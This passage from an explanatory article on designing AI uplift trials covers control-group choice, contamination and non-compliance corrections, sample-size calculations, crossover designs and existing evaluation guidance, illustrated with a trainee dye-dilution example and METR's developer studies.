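Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest removing control participants who use AI, and OpenAI disqualified such participants in its 2024 study. Removing them can make the estimate less accurate, because people who cheat may differ from people who don't.

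Suppose the quarter who cheat are weaker participants. None of them would succeed without the model and 20% would succeed with it, compared with 40% and 60% of everyone else. The model adds 20 points for both kinds of people, and the overall success rates are still 30% without the model and 50% with it. If the researchers remove the cheats, 40% of the remaining control participants succeed. The treatment arm still contains both kinds of people, so the measured uplift falls to 10 points, compared with 15 if the cheats are left in.

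Researchers usually use an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they then did. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this as the main analysis, and Hong and colleagues used it for their primary outcome. This approach keeps the two groups comparable but leaves the dilution in the result.

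The effect of access to a model includes people in the treatment arm who ignore it, but a control participant who secretly uses the model doesn't show what would happen if nobody had it.

### Correcting for non-compliance

Researchers can correct for the dilution by dividing the measured uplift by the difference between the arms in the share of people who use AI. In the example, everyone in the treatment arm and a quarter of the control arm use the model, so the corrected uplift is 15 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 20 points. This result, called the complier-average causal effect, estimates the uplift for compliers, the people who would use the model in the treatment arm but not in the control arm.

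The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much contamination affected the Active Site trial. About 97% of the treatment arm used the models (two of the 77 people withdrew without using them), and 5% of the control arm admitted using AI. Dividing the measured uplift for growing human cells, 13.6 points, by the difference of 0.92 gives a corrected uplift of about 14.8 points. If the seven people who gave no answer had all used AI, it would be about 16.4. Even these figures probably correct too much, because they treat a control participant who used AI once like someone who had it for eight weeks. Contamination therefore had little effect on this trial, unless many more people used AI than admitted it.

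The correction depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment affects people's results only through their use of AI. Discouragement in the control arm would break this assumption.
- Nobody does the reverse of what the researchers ask, using AI only when it is forbidden. This is usually plausible.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect another person's results. Advice from the treatment arm breaks this assumption, and a log of who used AI would not reveal it.
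- The researchers know how many people used AI, and secret use helped about as much as open use. If only half of the cheats in the example had admitted it, the corrected uplift would be 15 ÷ 0.875, or about 17 points instead of 20.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the corrected estimate may not apply to everyone. When the people who cheated had the most to gain, the measured uplift was 10 points, and the correction raises it to about 13. That figure is right for the people who obeyed the rules, but it is well below the overall average of 20.

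The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend the correction as a check on the main analysis. They also recommend tracking actual use with activity logs, browser extensions or screen recordings, and defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. If researchers set the cut-off afterwards, they could pick one that gives the corrected result they want.

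### Developers who won't work without AI

Some people will refuse to take part because they don't want to give up AI. METR (2026) describes how this undermined its trials with experienced open-source developers.

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is now a historical result about the tools of early 2025.

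A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

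More developers than before declined to join METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. But METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

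An invented example shows how large this selection bias can be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take nine hours each and four would take two hours each. AI would cut the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will find a saving of 10%. Random assignment makes that estimate correct for the six submitted tasks, but not for all ten. The correction for non-compliance can't help, because the other four tasks never entered the data.

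Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks after being assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, AI appears to save less time than it does. Measured uplift shrinks in the same way when struggling control participants drop out.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speedup. That seems right, but it is unclear by how much. Developers who refuse to work without AI expect it to help them a lot, but METR's first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be unreliable. The selection also seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

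Measurement was also a problem. Developers who set an AI agent to work often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that with AI they took on different kinds of tasks or produced work of a different quality, and comparing hours would not measure either difference.

In February 2026, METR said it was changing the design. One option is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because more people may agree to give up AI for a few days. Another is to give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from holding back the tasks where AI helps most. A third is to randomly assign each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. This would also make developers less likely to hold back tasks, but it would put off even more of the people who rely on AI and be worse at detecting an effect.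 METR also plans to make more use of surveys and records of ordinary work, which don't require anyone to stop using AI.

Laboratory trials may be less exposed to this bias for now, because novices don't already use AI to grow cells and so have no such habit to give up. But the bias can still arise when participants are recruited. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, which would have kept out people unwilling to risk eight weeks in the control arm. Stricter enforcement could make the bias worse if people who would otherwise have cheated don't sign up.

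One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests a way around this problem in workplace studies. Companies often introduce a new tool in stages, and if the order depends on something like geography rather than on who wants the tool most, the staff who are still waiting can serve as the control group. Those staff can keep using whatever AI they already have, so the comparison measures what the new tool adds to it.

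## How should a baseline be chosen, tested and reported?

Researchers can settle most arguments about a control group before they recruit anyone. They can start with the decision they want to inform and work out from it a dated list of the tools the group may use. For example, suppose a teaching laboratory wants to know whether to pay for a new AI model. It gives its trainee technicians a harmless warm-up task from the Active Site trial, in which novices prepared 15 samples of a yellow food dye at set concentrations.

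### From a decision to a list of tools

The right control group depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. These trainees already use a free chatbot, so the laboratory's manager needs to know what the new model would add to it. A ministry studying how far AI of any kind has changed technical training would need a control group without AI. Specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues advise researchers to state which tool or way of working the model would replace, and to match the control group to the threshold that the decision depends on.

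One of them also suggests asking decision-makers and subject experts, before the study starts, how well the task represents the real problem, and recording what they expect the results to imply. For example, the manager might commit to buying the model if it raises the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. A manager who can't name any result that would change the decision probably hasn't found the right comparison yet.

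The person modelled is a trainee in the first week of the job who has never used a laboratory pipette. The trainee has one three-hour session, no money to spend and no reason to hide the task. In a study of misuse, the person modelled might instead have six months and a few thousand dollars, but be unable to ask for help openly.

The laboratory can find out which resources trainees use by asking last year's intake and watching a few people work. Suppose they use web search, videos, the pipette maker's manual and the free chatbot, and go to a supervisor only when equipment breaks. The control group should then have all of these, including the supervisor on the same terms. Researchers who study attackers must instead justify each item from past cases and expert advice, so their list will be less certain.

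The date fixes the version of everything on the list and how skilled people are with AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people often mix up how well users do with AI now and how well they would do a few years after a launch. A dye experiment run in October 2026 can measure only how well users do at that time.

### Piloting, freezing and logging

A pilot should run the control condition exactly as planned, with people who will not take part in the main trial. It can reveal hidden handicaps, such as too little time, and tools missing from the list. For example, if several trainees look for an online dilution calculator, the laboratory could add one.

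A pilot can also be used to estimate the control group's success rate, but the estimate is usually poor. If 6 of 20 pilot participants prepare all the samples correctly, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 54%. With 12 successes among 40 people, the interval still runs from 17% to 47%. After their own pilot misled them about the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues concluded that realistic estimates may require larger pilots. Even the dye task was harder than they had planned for. The original standard allowed errors of up to 5%, but so few people met it that on the second day the researchers let people with errors of up to 10% move on to the next tasks.

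One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study proposes using AI agents as extra pilot participants, since they could cheaply expose loopholes and badly designed tasks. But an agent can't show how often people succeed without AI, so the control condition still needs a pilot with people.

After the pilot, the researchers should fix the toolset and register it publicly, together with the main outcome, the planned analysis and a rule for handling changes. AI models are harder to keep constant than a manual. In the last weeks of the Active Site trial, the treatment arm gained GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 as their developers released them. The trial therefore measured access to whatever three companies offered that summer, not to a fixed set of models. That is reasonable, but a control arm with existing AI would need the same rule for handling changes. The dye laboratory could save a fixed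 version of the chatbot or, if it can't, test equal numbers of participants from each arm every week so that an update affects both arms.

Some changes are unavoidable, and their timing matters. After the trial had ended, but before they knew which arm each participant belonged to, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, so they couldn't have picked the new threshold to favour one arm.

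Researchers can check logs during the trial to see whether participants use the resources they were given. If a third of the control trainees never open the manual, it might be because trainees don't read manuals, in which case the result is realistic, or because the link is broken. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring data quality and tool use during the trial, and setting limits in advance for when to pause it. A team that monitors use this way could repair the link in the first week.

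### How many people a realistic control group needs

Suppose 10% of trainees would succeed with the web and the manual but no AI, 30% would succeed if they also had the free chatbot, and 40% would succeed with the new model as well. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, each arm needs about

**7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

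people. The term in square brackets reflects how much results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the uplift. Against trainees without AI, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.24) ÷ 0.09, or about 29 people per arm. Against trainees with their usual chatbot, it is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353. The realistic comparison needs 12 times as many people, mainly because the uplift is a third as large and the formula squares it.

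| Success without the new model | Success with it | People per arm, 5% level | People per arm, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 29 | 49 |
| 30% | 45% | 160 | 271 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 | 599 |

The last column uses the stricter level that the *Principles and Guidelines* recommend for new claims about AI's effects.

These numbers give researchers an incentive to use weak control groups. If a funder insists on 80% power and the budget covers 60 people, the laboratory can comply by taking the chatbot away from the control group. This can happen without anyone intending to mislead. With 110 participants, the median in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, a study with two equal arms could reliably detect a rise from 30% to about 56%, but not a much smaller one.

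Running the realistic comparison with only 29 people per arm is also a poor option, because it would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the true 10-point uplift. A difference would have to reach about 24 points to count as significant, so any significant benefit would be more than twice the true one. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, and the *Principles and Guidelines* cite it as a reason for planning larger trials.

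A more detailed outcome can reduce the number of people needed. The laboratory could measure each trainee's average error instead of recording a pass or a fail. If errors had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the new model cut them by 3 points, the rule of thumb given earlier would require about 180 people per arm. The laboratory could also run a smaller trial and report the result as an estimate. With 100 people per arm, the confidence interval would extend about 13 points either side of the result. That would usually be too wide to show a 10-point benefit but narrow enough to rule out a 30-point one, which may be enough for a safety decision.

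### Comparing several toolsets in one trial

Researchers can measure how much a weak baseline matters. The dye laboratory could use the three-group design described earlier, with web-only, free-chatbot and new-model groups. The differences between the groups would show the total effect of AI (30 points), of which the older model accounts for 20 and the new model adds 10.

The smallest difference between arms determines how many people the experiment needs. Three arms of 353 would take 1,059 people, but the web-only arm can be much smaller because its differences from the others are large. If it has 29 people and the other two have 353 each, the total falls to 735. The extra arm also adds comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. Naming the main comparison in advance largely solves this, while correcting for all three comparisons would take about a third more people.

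METR's article on the Active Site trial argues that once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another AI model is straightforward. That is true if the same people choose among more models. A separate arm for each model needs its own participants, though all the arms can share one control group. The article also proposes large trials about every six months, each covering several models. Each trial could include the same web-only arm, with new recruits. Reusing an old control group's results would be cheaper, but the web and people's skills would have changed since then.

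The four-group factorial design described earlier would show how much the manual changes the new model's effect. Everyone would keep the other usual tools.

| | Without the new model | With the new model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manual | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| Manual | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Leaving the manual out would double the measured uplift. A trial of about 280 people could detect the average uplift of 15 points, but showing that the manual changes the uplift would take about 2,500, or nine times as many. The *Principles and Guidelines* give a figure of roughly four times, which holds when the interaction is as large as the main effect, but here it is two thirds as large. Few teams can run a trial that large, but those running a smaller factorial trial can still publish all four success rates and their uncertainty.

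### Letting each person work under both conditions

A crossover trial tests each trainee with and without the model, in random order, so differences in ability between trainees largely cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between trainees' two scores, a crossover needs (1 − *r*) ÷ 2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms. Suppose the laboratory marks the dye task out of 100, scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the model adds 10 points. Separate arms would need 128 people in total. With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover would need about 26, though each would have to attend twice.

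The drawback is that people learn from the first session. Suppose trainees average 50 points without the model and 60 with it in their first session, and practice adds 5 points in the second. Those who had the model first also score 6 points higher in the second session because of what it taught them.

| Order | Score with the model | Score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 60 | 50 + 5 + 6 = 61 | −1 |
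| Model second | 60 + 5 = 65 | 50 | +15 |

The average difference is 7 points, although the true uplift is 10. The effect of ordinary practice cancels out because it helped each condition equally often. But the model's lasting benefit raised scores only in the control condition, so half of it is subtracted from the measured uplift.

A longer gap between sessions won't make people forget basic skills such as holding a pipette, and a different second task helps only if it uses different skills. The researchers could discard the second session, but that would leave 13 people in each group and a confidence interval of about 16 points either side. A crossover is therefore a poor choice for the dye trainees, who are there to learn. It would suit experienced technicians better, since one more session would teach them little.

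### What the published guidance covers

The recent guidance favours openness about methods, and most of it recommends pilots and public commitments made before the results are known. It is much less specific about what a control group should have access to.

The standard control bundles mentioned earlier, which Paskov and colleagues' interviewees would adopt "where feasible", come closest. They would make results easier to compare, but the proposal doesn't specify what any bundle would contain. A bundle could also be wrong for a particular decision. For example, the dye laboratory's control group should have access to the free chatbot even if a standard bundle leaves it out.

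*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers uplift studies only in an appendix labeled preliminary. The appendix recommends disclosing which AI models the treatment group had, but its advice on control groups concerns monitoring and contamination. The main standard is stricter about human comparison groups for benchmarks. A report must at least state the time and resources these groups were given, and it earns full credit only if it also describes their incentives and the time they actually spent. Applying the same rule to control groups in uplift studies would be an easy improvement.

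One of the standard's examples shows the need for it. An imaginary developer counts a "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points" towards a higher risk rating, but doesn't say which tools the control group had. In the earlier example with the textbook and web search, the same model would have met that condition if the control group had the textbook, but fallen 15 points short if it had the web.

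The *Principles and Guidelines* are the most detailed of these documents. They ask researchers to justify the control condition (no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice) and to name it in the study's title. They also suggest, for fairness, offering the control group the AI after the study. That promise might also make control participants less discouraged. Researchers without better information are advised to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at the 0.5% significance level, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm for 80% power, compared with about 76 in the Active Site trial.

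METR's article offers no rule for choosing the control group's tools. Its twice-yearly schedule also depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a release, so it doesn't work for models whose weights anyone can download.

None of this guidance settles who should judge whether a toolset is realistic. A developer that chooses the control group's tools for a test of its own model has an interest in the result, and it may be unable to publish the full list of tools for a dangerous task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends showing sensitive details of benchmark tests to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement. The same body could review an uplift study's toolset before the trial begins.

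The Active Site trial, which predates the *Principles and Guidelines*, is the best example of many of these practices in use. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began and the statistical plan before they knew who was in which arm. They published a list of what each arm could use, logged searches and chats, and say the trial meets the 2025 version of CONSORT, the medical reporting standard. When the *Principles and Guidelines* appeared in 2026, they had not been through a pilot or a systematic review by other researchers. That year, Paskov and colleagues still described a field in which teams have no shared baselines and each reinvents its methods.

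In the *Principles and Guidelines* reporting template, the dye result might read: "Among first-week trainees, access to the new model raised the share who prepared all 15 samples correctly from 30% to 40% (difference 10 points, 95% confidence interval 3 to 17), compared with trainees who had the web, the manual and a free chatbot, in three-hour sessions in October 2026." The manager can see that the model probably clears the 5-point target, but the benefit could be smaller.

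### A checklist for judging an uplift claim

- What could the control group use, for how long, and at what date?
- Would the people whom the claim is about have had more help than that, or less?
- Apart from the model, did both arms have the same tools, training and time?
- Did the control group have the AI that was already public? If not, the result doesn't show what a new release adds.
- What were the success rates in both arms, and how uncertain is the difference? A ratio alone is not enough.
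- If the study found no significant uplift, was it large enough to detect one that would matter?
- Did the researchers fix the toolset and the main outcome in advance, and disclose any later changes?
- Is there evidence that control participants used the tools they had and stayed away from the ones they didn't?
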